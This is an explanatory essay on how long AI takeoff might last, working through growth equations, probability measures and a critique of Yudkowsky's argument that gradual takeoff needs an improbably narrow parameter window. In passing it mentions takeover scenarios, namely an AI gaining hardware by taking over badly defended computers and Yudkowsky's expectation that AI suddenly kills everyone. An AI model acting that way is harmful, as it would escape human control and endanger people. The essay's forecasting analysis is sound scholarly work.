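# When does a range of AI takeoff parameters count as improbably narrow?

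## Growth equations, takeoff and probability measures

AI takeoff is the period in which AI capability rises from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its likely length is disputed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought in 2014 that it could plausibly take days or weeks. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect a slower takeoff, in which the fastest year probably brings more than three years' worth of progress at recent rates, but probably less than ten.

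These forecasts rest on a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers find the easy improvements early. In the simplest models, a single number determines which effect is stronger, and some writers have argued that a gradual takeoff is unlikely because it needs that number to fall in a very narrow range. Judging this argument requires one growth equation and a few ideas from probability theory.

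### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability or efficiency of AI. The usual model is

dA/dt = g·A^q

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and g is a positive constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent q determines how strongly the level of A affects its own growth. The percentage growth rate is the speed divided by A, or g·A^(q−1). Each time A doubles, this rate changes by a factor of 2^(q−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−q) times as long as the last.

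At q = 1 that factor is 1, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If q is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls, and if q is above 1, the doublings get shorter. The table shows how much the cases diverge when the first doubling takes one year.

| q | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
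|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | 512 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 23 years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times as long | 1.9 years |
| 1 | equally long | 1 year |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 16 days |
| 2 | half as long | 17 hours |

When q is above 1, the lengths of successive doublings add up to a finite total, even if there are infinitely many. A therefore reaches infinity at a definite date in the model, which is known as singular growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts an early example with q = 2 from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In 1985 Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the next half a year, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

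Ord doubts that anyone working in the field takes the infinity literally. The usual view is that the equation fits for a while, perhaps across a huge range of capability, and then fails as AI nears some limit. Davidson and Houlden include this failure in their model by weakening the feedback a little with every doubling until progress stops at a ceiling.

The value q = 1 is the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth. Growth stays exponential forever only if q is exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition. A gradual takeoff does not require this precision. At q = 0.999, A grows as the thousandth power of time, which is technically slower than any exponential, but after a hundred doublings each one takes only 7% longer than it did at the start, a difference too small to detect in any takeoff. If "gradual" is defined by a shortest and a longest acceptable duration, a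 whole interval of values of q qualifies, and this interval is the takeoff window.

All this assumes that the speed of progress is some power of A. Other forms behave differently. Ord gives the example of a speed proportional to A·log(A), which makes A grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and modellers of AI progress have borrowed it:

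dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress; at lower values, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, L is constant, the power of A is 1 − β, and growth slows for any positive β.

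Automation removes the constant. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing hardware, C, and let A measure efficiency. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same machines, so L = C·A. Putting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

which is the growth equation again, with g = δ·C^λ and

q = 1 + λ − β

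Ord derives the exponent this way (writing r for what is q here), and Chan and colleagues arrive at the same one. The step L = C·A is natural for gains in efficiency, but Chan and colleagues call the claim that the effective workforce grows in proportion "potentially questionable" where AI becomes cleverer instead of cheaper to run.

The exponent equals 1 exactly when λ = β. Most of the literature writes this condition as r = 1, where r = λ/β is the returns parameter. This parameter is the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The growth rate of A is δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If research labour grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate stays constant only if the gain from growing labour, λ times labour's growth rate, offsets the loss from harder problems, β times A's growth rate. A therefore grows λ/β times as fast as labour. When r is above 1, doubling effort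 more than doubles the automated workforce, which is more than enough to double effort again, so progress accelerates.

In a worked example, Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three branches of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. (λ is usually read as a measure of duplicated work, which would keep it at or below 1.) These values give q = 1.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. With their starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the first nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time the growth rate is more than ten times what it was. The infinite series sums to about 19 months, so in the model all the later doublings, infinitely many of them, happen within about two months.

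In that example r and q are both about 1.39, because β happens to be close to 1. In general

q − 1 = β·(r − 1)

and the two numbers can lie at very different distances from the threshold. Davidson and Houlden assume that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, which reduces the exponent on labour; their r uses the reduced exponent in place of λ. In one illustration they set the reduced exponent at 0.3 and r at 2.5. That looks far above the threshold, but β is then only 0.12 and q is 1.18, and software has to double more than five times before the pace of progress doubles once.

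### Measures, densities and priors

Suppose someone throws a dart at a square board 40 centimetres wide, and only the dart's distance from the left edge matters. A measure is a rule that assigns a size to sets of possible values, here sets of distances. Ordinary length is a measure that gives a strip one centimetre wide the size 1 and the whole board the size 40. A probability measure gives the whole board the size 1, so the size of a strip can serve as the chance that the dart lands in it.

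Probability measures often come from a density, a curve whose height at each point is the probability per centimetre. The area under the curve above a strip is the strip's probability. If a blindfolded thrower scatters darts evenly over the board, the density is flat and every one-centimetre strip has a 2.5% chance of being hit. If a good player aims for the middle, the density has a tall peak there. The central strip may then get half the darts and a strip near the edge almost none, though both are still one centimetre wide.

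A single exact distance, say 20 centimetres with every further decimal place zero, has no width, so the area above it is zero and its probability is 0 under any density. Mathematicians say that such a set has measure zero. The dart can still land there, because it always lands at some exact distance, and each of those had probability 0 beforehand. A thin strip around the point has some width, and its probability depends on how high the density is there.

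Some probability measures also cannot be described by a density. If a magnet behind the board pulls some of the darts onto the line at exactly 20 centimetres, that one value may have a probability of 30%. Similarly, a growth exponent of exactly q = 1 has probability 0 under every density, and it can have a higher probability only if something in the world singles out that value.

A prior is a person's probability distribution before considering a given piece of evidence. Somebody who knows nothing about the thrower might begin with a flat density, and replace it with a peaked one after seeing old holes clustered in the middle of the board. A prior for one purpose can itself rest on a good deal of earlier evidence. Davidson and Houlden needed a distribution for the factor by which full automation of AI research would initially speed up software progress. They compared surveys of researchers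 with several rough calculations, most of which gave factors between 5 and 28, and settled on a log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32. Log-uniform means flat on a logarithmic scale, so the factor is as likely to lie between 2 and 4 as between 4 and 8, 8 and 16, or 16 and 32. A density flat in the factor itself, over the same range, would reduce the chance of a value between 2 and 4 from a quarter to a fifteenth and put more than half of the probability above 16.

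### What "narrow" can mean

The interval from q = 0.9 to q = 1.1, chosen purely for illustration, has length 0.2. Someone who calls it narrow may mean that it is short, but its length is a fact about the q scale. We can infer little about AI from that length until we choose units for A, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the level of AI technology has no natural units. Data determine exponents such as β only up to a common scale.

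If one researcher records A and another records its square, both describe the same history, but the second finds an exponent half as far from 1, so the interval shrinks to 0.95–1.05. A third who records the square root gets 0.8–1.2. Taking a logarithm moves the threshold itself. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, while their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially, because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. The same record therefore has an exponent of 0 on the rating scale and 1 on the scale of strength.

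The returns parameter, r, is more robust. Tadepalli shows that it can be identified directly from data, because squaring A or taking its square root rescales the feedback from labour and the difficulty of new ideas by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. But an interval's length in r differs from its length in q and depends on β. With β at 1.01, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, the interval covers values of r from about 0.9 to 1.1. With β at 0.12, as in Davidson and Houlden's example, it covers values from 0.17 to 1.83, which few people would call narrow.

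"Narrow" may also mean a small share of the possible values. Measuring that share requires stating the full range. The interval is a tenth of the range from 0 to 2 but a hundredth of the range from 0 to 20. If q has no upper limit, the interval has no definite share. Even when the range is fixed, the share depends on the choice of variable, as the two distributions over the speed-up factor showed. Values from 2 to 4 fill a quarter of the range on a logarithmic scale and a fifteenth on a linear one.

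Finally, the speaker may mean that q is unlikely to lie in the interval, a claim that needs a probability measure. A tenth of the range has a probability of a tenth if the density is flat over that range and in that variable, as with the blindfolded thrower's dart. A density with a peak near 1 could give the same interval most of the probability. A longer interval can also be less probable. The interval from 5 to 50 is 225 times as long, but somebody who has studied the research equation may think it much less likely to contain q.

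Economists' use of the term "knife-edge" suggests that exponential growth is vanishingly unlikely. Ord replies that this follows if one fixes the power-law form and then supposes a random exponent, in which case the conclusion depends mostly on the assumed form. "Random" also needs a distribution, since the magnet on the dartboard produces random results too. The distribution matters even more for a takeoff window, which has some width, because no general rule about exact points settles its probability. Solving the growth equation tells us how long the window is in q, but we still need to justify a measure over the growth parameters before we can infer that a short window is improbable.

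## The argument that gradual takeoff needs a narrow window

The narrow-window argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He made it in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. They later published the debate as a book, with the argument in the chapters "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff". Yudkowsky expected that an AI would at some point improve itself, over weeks or hours, until it was far smarter than anything else around. He called this "FOOM".

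He has made at least four versions of the argument, about laws of diminishing returns, lengths of time, possible minds and levels of skill. In each version, he treats the gradual or human-sized cases as a small part of a larger space. That space differs between versions, so each version needs its own measure.

### Diminishing returns of exactly the right kind

Yudkowsky begins with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the returns grow linearly, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, they compound. For most of history, he argues, whatever was doing the improving stayed about the same. Natural selection built better brains without getting better at building them, and human brains built up science and technology while their basic design hardly changed. An AI that can rewrite its own algorithms is different because its output improves the system that produces it.

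A program that can improve itself may gain very little from doing so. A compiler, which translates program code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code, but it gains perhaps 50% in speed and then never improves again. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion when improvements do lead to further improvements. The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* collects his statements of what a gradual takeoff between these two outcomes would need, including an "exactly right law of diminishing returns".

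1. An AI that improves its own algorithms feeds its output back into the process that improves it.
2. Under such feedback, growth either peters out or explodes, unless returns diminish at exactly the right rate.
3. Few of the possible laws of diminishing returns have exactly the right rate.
4. A gradual takeoff is therefore improbable.

The large space in this argument contains every possible law of diminishing returns. Each law is a whole curve, and a space of curves has no obvious equivalent of length or area. Yudkowsky does not state a measure, and the third premise seems to assume that the curves, or their exponents, are spread out evenly. He adds that real progress comes with jumps and bottlenecks, which feedback would amplify, so a smooth takeoff would also need bumps in the right places. But any fully detailed history is improbable for the same reason, including each particular explosion,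 so the relevant quantity is the combined probability of all the histories that count as gradual.

The word "exactly" makes the second premise too strong, since growth exponents slightly above or below 1 also allow a gradual takeoff. There are also outcomes besides fizzling and exploding. Ord, for example, counts cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress as recursive self-improvement. Even the bond example fits the premise badly, because reinvested interest grows exponentially at any interest rate, and a low enough rate makes the growth arbitrarily slow. A reader of "Hard Takeoff" made this point about Yudkowsky's equation for the bond, in which no value of the multiplier is special.

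Yudkowsky uses a looser definition of failure. He counts an AI as "flatlined" in a case where it is still improving but will need fifty years to make the changes it has already thought of. By this standard, slow growth counts as failure because people would find it slow, so the argument depends on how long the improvement takes.

### Goetz's objection and the asteroid

"Hard Takeoff" ends with a disclaimer that no mathematics could quantitatively predict the course of a takeoff, because of the jumps, bottlenecks and sudden insights involved, so Yudkowsky made only qualitative predictions. A commenter, Phil Goetz, asked whether this was a reason to say "I don't know what will happen". He argued that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot call the right law of diminishing returns unlikely, or say that an explosion might take an hour or a day but not six months.

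Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth. (A keyhole is a small region of space near a planet where gravity would bend a passing asteroid's path towards a later collision.) Similarly, he thought one could predict that a badly designed AI would miss the small target of being friendly to humans, even though nobody can say exactly what it will end up wanting.

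He is right that a person can be ignorant of a path and still confident that it will miss a small target. Someone who buys a lottery ticket cannot predict the winning number and correctly expects to lose. But the buyer knows that the draw gives every number the same chance. Similarly, repeated telescope and radar observations of an asteroid determine its orbit to within some error, which gives a probability distribution over the places where it may cross.

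Suppose a keyhole is 600 metres wide, and astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a 600-kilometre line, with every point equally likely. The chance of hitting the keyhole is one in a thousand. If better observations narrow the line to six kilometres around the keyhole, the chance rises to one in ten, and if they narrow it to six kilometres elsewhere, the chance falls to zero. In both cases the keyhole is still 600 metres wide. Estimates for Apophis changed in the same way in December 2004. The calculated chance that it would hit Earth in 2029 rose to almost 3% as observations came in, then fell sharply when astronomers found the asteroid in older images.

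AI takeoff has no equivalent of the orbital measurements. Nobody has observed a series of takeoffs, or measured the returns to AI research precisely enough for the measurement error to supply a probability distribution. A distribution could instead come from less precise evidence about returns, from a rule for expressing ignorance, or from a preference for simple laws. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recommended combining the evidence with a preference for simple laws. He wrote that an ideal model would "weight prior probability by simplicity and regularity" and then update on history. Such a prior might well favour gradual takeoff, since exponential growth is about as simple as a growth law can be. Goetz therefore asked for too much if he meant that Yudkowsky had to predict the path, but he was right that "unlikely" needs a quantitative basis, which the size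 of a keyhole does not provide.

### The human timescale keyhole

In the same reply, Yudkowsky restated his prediction that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole", meaning that an AI will be either so slow that it seems stuck to humans or so fast that it seems to explode. He thought this sounded radical only because people mistake their own narrow conditions for the whole universe. Liveable temperatures are rare too, since most of the universe is far colder or far hotter than Earth.

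1. A takeoff could last anything from seconds to many centuries.
2. The durations that people could follow and react to make up a small part of that range.
3. Nothing ties the speed of a self-improving AI to the speed of human affairs.
4. A takeoff will therefore probably be too fast for people to react to, or so slow that it hardly counts as one.

The space consists of possible durations, and the tacit measure is flat on a logarithmic scale. Yudkowsky comes close to stating this in the 2013 paper. He argues that if someone cannot predict a quantity on "a wide logarithmic scale", it is unlikely to fall within a factor of three of some sweet spot, so scenarios that need the sweet spot are improbable from the start.

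How improbable a gradual takeoff looks depends on the range of possible durations and on how probability is spread over that range. If durations run from one second to a thousand years and probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a takeoff lasting between one and thirty years has about a one-in-seven chance. If the shortest possible takeoff lasts a day, the chance is 27%. Neither figure makes a gradual takeoff very surprising. Spreading probability evenly over ordinary time, again up to a thousand years, cuts the chance to 3%, but it also implies a 97% chance that takeoff will last more than thirty years, whereas the logarithmic scale puts most of the remaining probability on takeoffs shorter than a year.

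Goetz disputed the third premise. He wrote that humans would at first do all the work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and that even afterwards the AI would depend for a time on the human economy, for instance to build parts. If so, human timescales shape at least the beginning of a takeoff, and he was asking only about the first year or decade. The comparison with temperature has a similar weakness, because the fraction of the universe's volume that is liveable is a poor guide to the temperature of a house, which people built and heat.

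### Bottleneck or breakthrough

The 2013 paper places the small region elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagines a curve relating the total effort spent on improving a mind to the intelligence that results. Natural selection improved minds along this curve through steady outside pressure. A self-improving AI has to supply that pressure itself, so its current intelligence determines how fast it improves.

1. A mind too weak to make significant improvements to itself gets stuck near the bottom of the curve unless it has outside help.
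2. A mind strong enough to start climbing gets stronger as it climbs, and so climbs faster.
3. Between these lie minds that improve themselves steadily but slowly, in a border that "need not be wide".
4. Any mind in the border is moving towards the explosive region.
5. Slow self-improvement is therefore uncommon, and does not last.

The space is now the set of possible self-improving minds, and the border is a range of starting abilities. The growth equation with a fixed exponent q has no such border, because its returns are the same at every level of A. The argument tacitly uses a measure that spreads minds evenly over the levels of ability at which they begin to improve themselves. Yudkowsky gives a rough distribution for where the border lies. He expects a self-sustaining process to need much more ability than a better optimising compiler and significantly less than a fast, parallel copy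 of the mathematician John von Neumann, but he says this estimate rests mostly on ignorance.

An even spread of starting points does not match his account of how AI develops. In 2008 he wrote that programmers' own work would drive an AI's progress until it could improve itself. An AI that rises gradually from below the border has to cross it, however narrow it is. How long the crossing takes depends on the AI's speed as well as the border's width, and minds within the border improve slowly by definition.

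The fourth premise does not depend on a measure, since it concerns the direction in which minds move. But that direction does not determine how long the process takes. An AI can accelerate throughout and still take decades to reach superintelligence, and Yudkowsky himself says that the period between sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

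Yudkowsky has two further reasons for thinking that slow cases will not last. One is that an AI might suddenly acquire much more hardware, by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers on the internet. He suggests that a 10,000-fold increase in computing power might make the "flatlined" AI progress only ten times as fast. That would cut its remaining fifty years of changes to five, which many people would still call gradual. But he adds that later improvements would also run on the extra hardware. This would strengthen the feedback, so the five years might shrink further.

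The other reason is competition. Some AI projects might need centuries to reach superintelligence, he writes, but these are irrelevant because a faster project that starts later will overtake them. This would shift probability towards short takeoffs even if most projects were slow, because the fastest project would determine how long the takeoff lasts. The effect is large if project speeds vary widely and independently, but smaller if projects use similar methods and learn from one another, because the fastest is then not much faster than the rest.

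### Human-level skill as a small target

In a Facebook post quoted in *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to a board game. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program made by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. While the first game still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky tweeted that he would be most surprised if either side won the match with three games instead of four or five.

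1. Possible levels of skill extend far below and far above the human level.
2. Human-level skill is a small region of this range, with nothing special about it.
3. DeepMind fixed the date in advance, so nothing made the program's skill match Lee's on that day.
4. One side was therefore probably much stronger than the other.

AlphaGo won by four games to one, as one would expect from the argument, but this is weak evidence for it. If the games are independent and AlphaGo wins each with probability p, the probability of a three–two result, whoever wins, is 10p²(1−p)². For evenly matched players this is 62.5%, so they produce a more lopsided score 37.5% of the time. If AlphaGo had an 80% chance of winning each game, the score would be lopsided 74% of the time, only about twice as often. The exact score is also evidence against an overwhelming advantage. A program that wins 99% of its games has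 about a 5% chance of winning four–one, compared with 41% for one that wins 80%.

The tacit measure spreads skill evenly over a very long scale, and its units can be chosen as freely as those of A. Yudkowsky also measures the range in time, joking that AI was roughly as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January". The time an AI spends in a region is the region's width divided by the speed of progress. That speed was known for Go, but it is the point in dispute in an argument about takeoff, so nobody can assume rapid progress in order to show that AI will pass quickly through the human range.

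The third premise is also harder to apply to AI takeoff. Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind had not issued its challenge when AlphaGo seemed just barely good enough. If it had, a close match would have been likely, however small the human range. Employers have a reason to hand research tasks to AI at about the point when it first does them well enough to be worth using. And since takeoff by definition starts when AI is at roughly human level, the chance of finding AI at that level when takeoff begins is not small.

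### What history says about returns

Yudkowsky also argues that history nearly rules out a gradual takeoff. This argument is about returns and does not depend on the size of any window. Natural selection worked on the brains of human ancestors by much the same method throughout, and the later improvements did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. Human intelligence required a brain only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times. He infers that the returns to improving minds had not begun to diminish by the time evolution reached humans. Human brains of roughly fixed design then produced technology at an exponential or slightly faster pace. In both cases, he expects that feeding the results back into the improver would make progress much faster. He endorses FOOM because he thinks history has falsified most regular growth curves that would not lead to it.

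Roughly translated into the research equation, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), a constant improver means constant L. Linear progress then means β = 1, and exponential progress means β = 0. If AI does the research instead and λ = 1, the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, is 1 in the linear case and 2 in the exponential case.

Yudkowsky summarises the evolution of brains as "linear or mildly accelerating", which on this translation puts q at or a little above the threshold, close to the values that produce gradual takeoffs. Only the record of human technology points towards a q of 2, and the improver was not constant in that case because, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, farming and industry supported ever more people, including more inventors. When L is growing, exponential progress is compatible with a β well above zero, and so with a lower q. Whether progress in intelligence is linear also depends on how one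 measures intelligence. The translation leaves out much of Yudkowsky's reasoning, which involves several linked processes instead of one, but it shows that "no diminishing returns so far" does not by itself imply an explosion within weeks.

Even so, evidence of this kind can indicate the value of q, which an argument from narrowness cannot. If the evidence showed that q was close to 2, the width of the takeoff window would hardly matter, and if q was close to 1, a gradual takeoff could be likely even though the window was narrow.

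Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that we can learn much from evolution here. In an essay discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at human tasks because evolution was not selecting for usefulness. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so he expects it to rise more steadily than it did between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance that treats smooth progress as the default. In his view, the leap to humans shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. His complaint has some force, but a default of smooth progress and an even spread of probability over laws of returns are both priors that need justification.

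### Replies from Hanson, Christiano and Shlegeris

Hanson answered in 2008 that whether self-improving AI counts as something new depends on which abstractions one uses. Earlier kinds of growth had also opened new channels for growth, and he wanted to know how similar those cases were. Yudkowsky thought this response was weak if the chosen abstraction was too coarse to describe the feedback loop.

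Yudkowsky later attributed a fuller position to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this account, world economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades even though intelligent people reinvest the gains from their discoveries, and replacing some of those people with machines need not change the pattern. Growth would speed up gradually as AI took over more of the work, and Hanson had estimated that the economy would eventually double somewhere between once a month and once a year. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows enough to give such a specific range, though he admitted that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious way to argue. His own keyhole argument is open to a similar objection, because saying that a duration will probably fall outside a range also requires knowing how durations are distributed.

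Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This definition refers to no threshold and does not require growth to stay near exponential. If world output followed the growth equation with q = 2, it would double in four years, then in two, then in one. That growth is singular, but it still counts as slow by Christiano's definition. An argument that q must lie very near 1 therefore does not apply to this kind of gradual takeoff.

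Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that the curve will not be smooth in this way. He expects output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He argues that an earlier system may contain 95% of the same technology but have less than 10% of the impact. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his related point that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know which quantity to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time. These arguments do not rely on a narrow window. They concern how technical progress affects the world, which an equation for A alone does not describe.

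Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, said in 2019 that the mathematical models of AI progress he made up mostly came out "pretty continuous". He also sometimes felt that something might have to "click" before AI became capable in some important way, and said he was very confused overall. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* discusses how his remark and Yudkowsky's argument can both be right. Part of the answer is that "continuous" and "gradual" mean different things. Every solution of the growth equation is continuous until it reaches infinity, including those that get there within a week, so a continuous model may still produce a very short takeoff.

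How much tuning a gradual takeoff seems to need can also depend on whether someone varies only the growth exponent or another parameter. The same wiki page points to a model with an additional parameter, in which takeoff is continuous over a large range of that parameter's values.

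## How wide the window is

Once someone has chosen a shortest acceptable duration, T_min, and a longest, T_max, the growth equation determines both ends of the takeoff window.

### Three worked cases

Suppose takeoff consists of N doublings of A, so the total improvement factor is M = 2^N. The first doubling takes a time D, and each later one takes x = 2^(1−q) times as long as the one before. The total is a geometric series:

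T = D + Dx + Dx² + … + Dx^(N−1) = D(1 − x^N)/(1 − x)

At q = 1 the total is N·D. A higher q always means a shorter takeoff, so T_max sets the lowest exponent in the window and T_min the highest. The equation has no closed-form solution for q, but a spreadsheet can solve it quickly. The table uses limits of six months and ten years.

| Doublings (N) | First doubling (D) | Duration if q = 1 | Takeoff window in q | Width |
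|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 month | 20 months | 0.78 to 1.25 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1 day | 20 days | 0.47 to 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 1 month | 16.7 years | 1.01 to 1.26 | 0.25 |

Twenty doublings multiply A by about a million. If the first takes a month, exponential growth completes all twenty in 20 months, well within the limits. At the slow edge of the window, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last, and the twentieth takes about a year and a half. At the fast edge, each takes 16% less time than the last, and the twentieth takes about a day.

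If the first doubling takes one day, exponential growth ends in 20 days, which is too fast to count as gradual. Only growth that slows down substantially lasts six months. If there are 200 doublings and the first takes one month, exponential growth is too slow, and only accelerating growth finishes within ten years. The window excludes q = 1 in both cases, so "gradual" and "exponential" are different conditions, and proving that q is exactly 1 would rule out a gradual takeoff.

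### What makes a window narrow

When q is well below 1, x is well above 1 and the last few doublings take up most of the time. The total is then close to D·x^N/(x − 1). Since x^N = M^(1−q), taking logarithms gives

ln T ≈ ln D + (1 − q)·ln M − ln(x − 1)

The last term changes slowly with q. Ignoring it, a fall of Δq in the exponent adds Δq·ln M to ln T, so the distance between the two ends of the window is

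width ≈ ln(T_max/T_min)/ln M

For 20 doublings and limits that differ by a factor of 20, the rule gives 3.0/13.9, or 0.22. The exact width in the one-day case is 0.27, and the term it neglects accounts for nearly all of the difference. The first doubling time does not appear in the rule. A faster start moves the window down the scale but changes its width only a little.

Below the threshold, a window is narrow if the improvement factor M is large or the time limits are strict. The width depends on the logarithm of each, so only a large change in either shrinks it much. Raising M from a million to a trillion only halves it. If the longest acceptable takeoff is twice the shortest, the width is about 1/N, or 0.05 for 20 doublings.

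The rule fails above the threshold because the doublings there get shorter so quickly that their number hardly matters. Even infinitely many take only D/(1 − x) in total. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as 1/(g·(q − 1)), where g is the initial percentage growth rate. M does not appear in this limit, so the window is still 0.25 wide for 200 doublings and would still run from about 1.01 to 1.26 for infinitely many.

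The starting speed matters much more here. If the first doubling takes a day, the window for infinitely many doublings runs only from 1.0004 to 1.008. A slower start widens the window. With the 4.5-month first doubling that Chan and colleagues use, the window for 20 doublings runs from 0.96 to 3.0, which easily includes their illustrative exponent of 1.39.

An upper end of 3, however, should raise suspicion. A takeoff at q = 3 lasts six months, but few people living through it would call it gradual. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about five weeks and the third about nine days. The other 17 happen within the last three days.

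A stricter definition could also rule out any doubling that takes less than a week. If the first doubling takes one month, this lowers the upper end of the window from 1.25 to 1.11 for 20 doublings, and leaves only values from 1.008 to 1.011 for 200 doublings. Under this definition, a large M narrows the window on both sides of the threshold, as the narrow-window argument requires.

Two hundred doublings are an improvement by a factor of about 10^60, though, far more than most forecasts allow for. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the room for efficiency gains after full automation at 6 to 16 factors of ten, which is 20 to 53 doublings. They take the recent doubling time of AI software to be three months, so with their initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, the first doubling takes between three days and six weeks. With the original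 limits of six months and ten years, these inputs give windows of the following widths:

| Doublings | First doubling: 6 weeks | First doubling: 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 53 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The narrowest of these windows runs from 0.87 to 0.99 and excludes exponential growth, which would finish in five months. The one-week rule would narrow the windows further, leaving exponents from 0.96 to 1.04 for 53 doublings that start at one a month. That window is small compared with the distance from q = 0 to q = 2, but it is far from a knife-edge.

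The same formula implies that a takeoff cannot be shorter than its first doubling, however high the exponent q is. If that doubling takes a month, no value of q produces the takeoff of weeks or hours that Yudkowsky expected. A takeoff that fast would need something else to speed up the first doubling, such as the sudden gain in hardware that he also discussed.

Real progress would also be less regular than a geometric series. Li and colleagues model improvements that arrive at random moments, and more often as A rises. This randomness doesn't change the threshold, but it makes the ends of the window less sharp. In the example from Chan and colleagues, if each improvement doubles A, the infinite series still takes 19 months on average, but in one run out of ten it takes less than 10 months or more than 32.

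Uncertainty about q can have a larger effect than the random timing of improvements. Just above the threshold, total time is inversely proportional to q − 1, so a takeoff longer than some time t requires q to fall within a range whose width is proportional to 1/t. Li and colleagues show that if the density of q is continuous and positive at the threshold, the probability of a takeoff longer than t eventually falls only as 1/t. Very long singular takeoffs are then unlikely, but much less so than under random timing alone, where the probability falls exponentially.

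### The window on a scale of durations

Yudkowsky's keyhole argument is about durations, so we can calculate the width of its window without a growth equation. The window runs from six months to ten years, which is a factor of 20, or 1.3 powers of ten. The full range runs from one second to a billion years, which is 16.5 powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the window therefore covers 1.3/16.5 of the range, or about 8%.

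As with the window of one to thirty years considered earlier, the share depends on the endpoints:

| Shortest duration | Longest duration | Share between 6 months and 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 billion years | 8% |
| 1 hour | 1,000 years | 19% |
| 1 day | 100 years | 29% |
| 1 month | 100 years | 42% |

Extending the range in either direction can make the window's share of it arbitrarily small. Few people would call a billion-year process a takeoff, and including such durations makes gradual takeoffs look rarer without adding evidence about AI.

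The growth equation does constrain the answer somewhat. With 20 doublings and a first doubling of one month, the shortest possible takeoff is one month. At q = 0, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last, the total is about 87,000 years. The window covers 22% of the logarithmic scale between those two durations, the same figure the width rule gives. The figures match because, well below the threshold, equal steps in q multiply the duration by roughly equal factors, so an even spread over q is roughly an even spread over the logarithm of time.

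Above the threshold, the window's width depends on whether it is measured in exponents or in the logarithm of duration. With the same inputs, every exponent from 1.25 to infinity gives a takeoff of between one and six months. A uniform distribution over exponents from 1 to 10 would therefore put almost all of its probability on takeoffs of that length, but a uniform distribution over the logarithm of duration would give them only the same weight as takeoffs of six months to three years.

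### Other growth laws

All the windows in q assume that the speed of progress is a fixed power of A. For a general law, dA/dt = f(A), each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), and adding these up gives the length of the takeoff:

T = ∫ dA/f(A)

Ord classes growth as singular if this integral stays finite as A goes to infinity. Every power law with q above 1 meets this condition. For f(A) = A·log(A), the integral grows without limit, though extremely slowly. The result is doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. This is faster than exponential growth but slower than singular growth.

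Ord suggests how such a law might arise. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log(A) because they learn a little from one another, then total progress is proportional to A·log(A).

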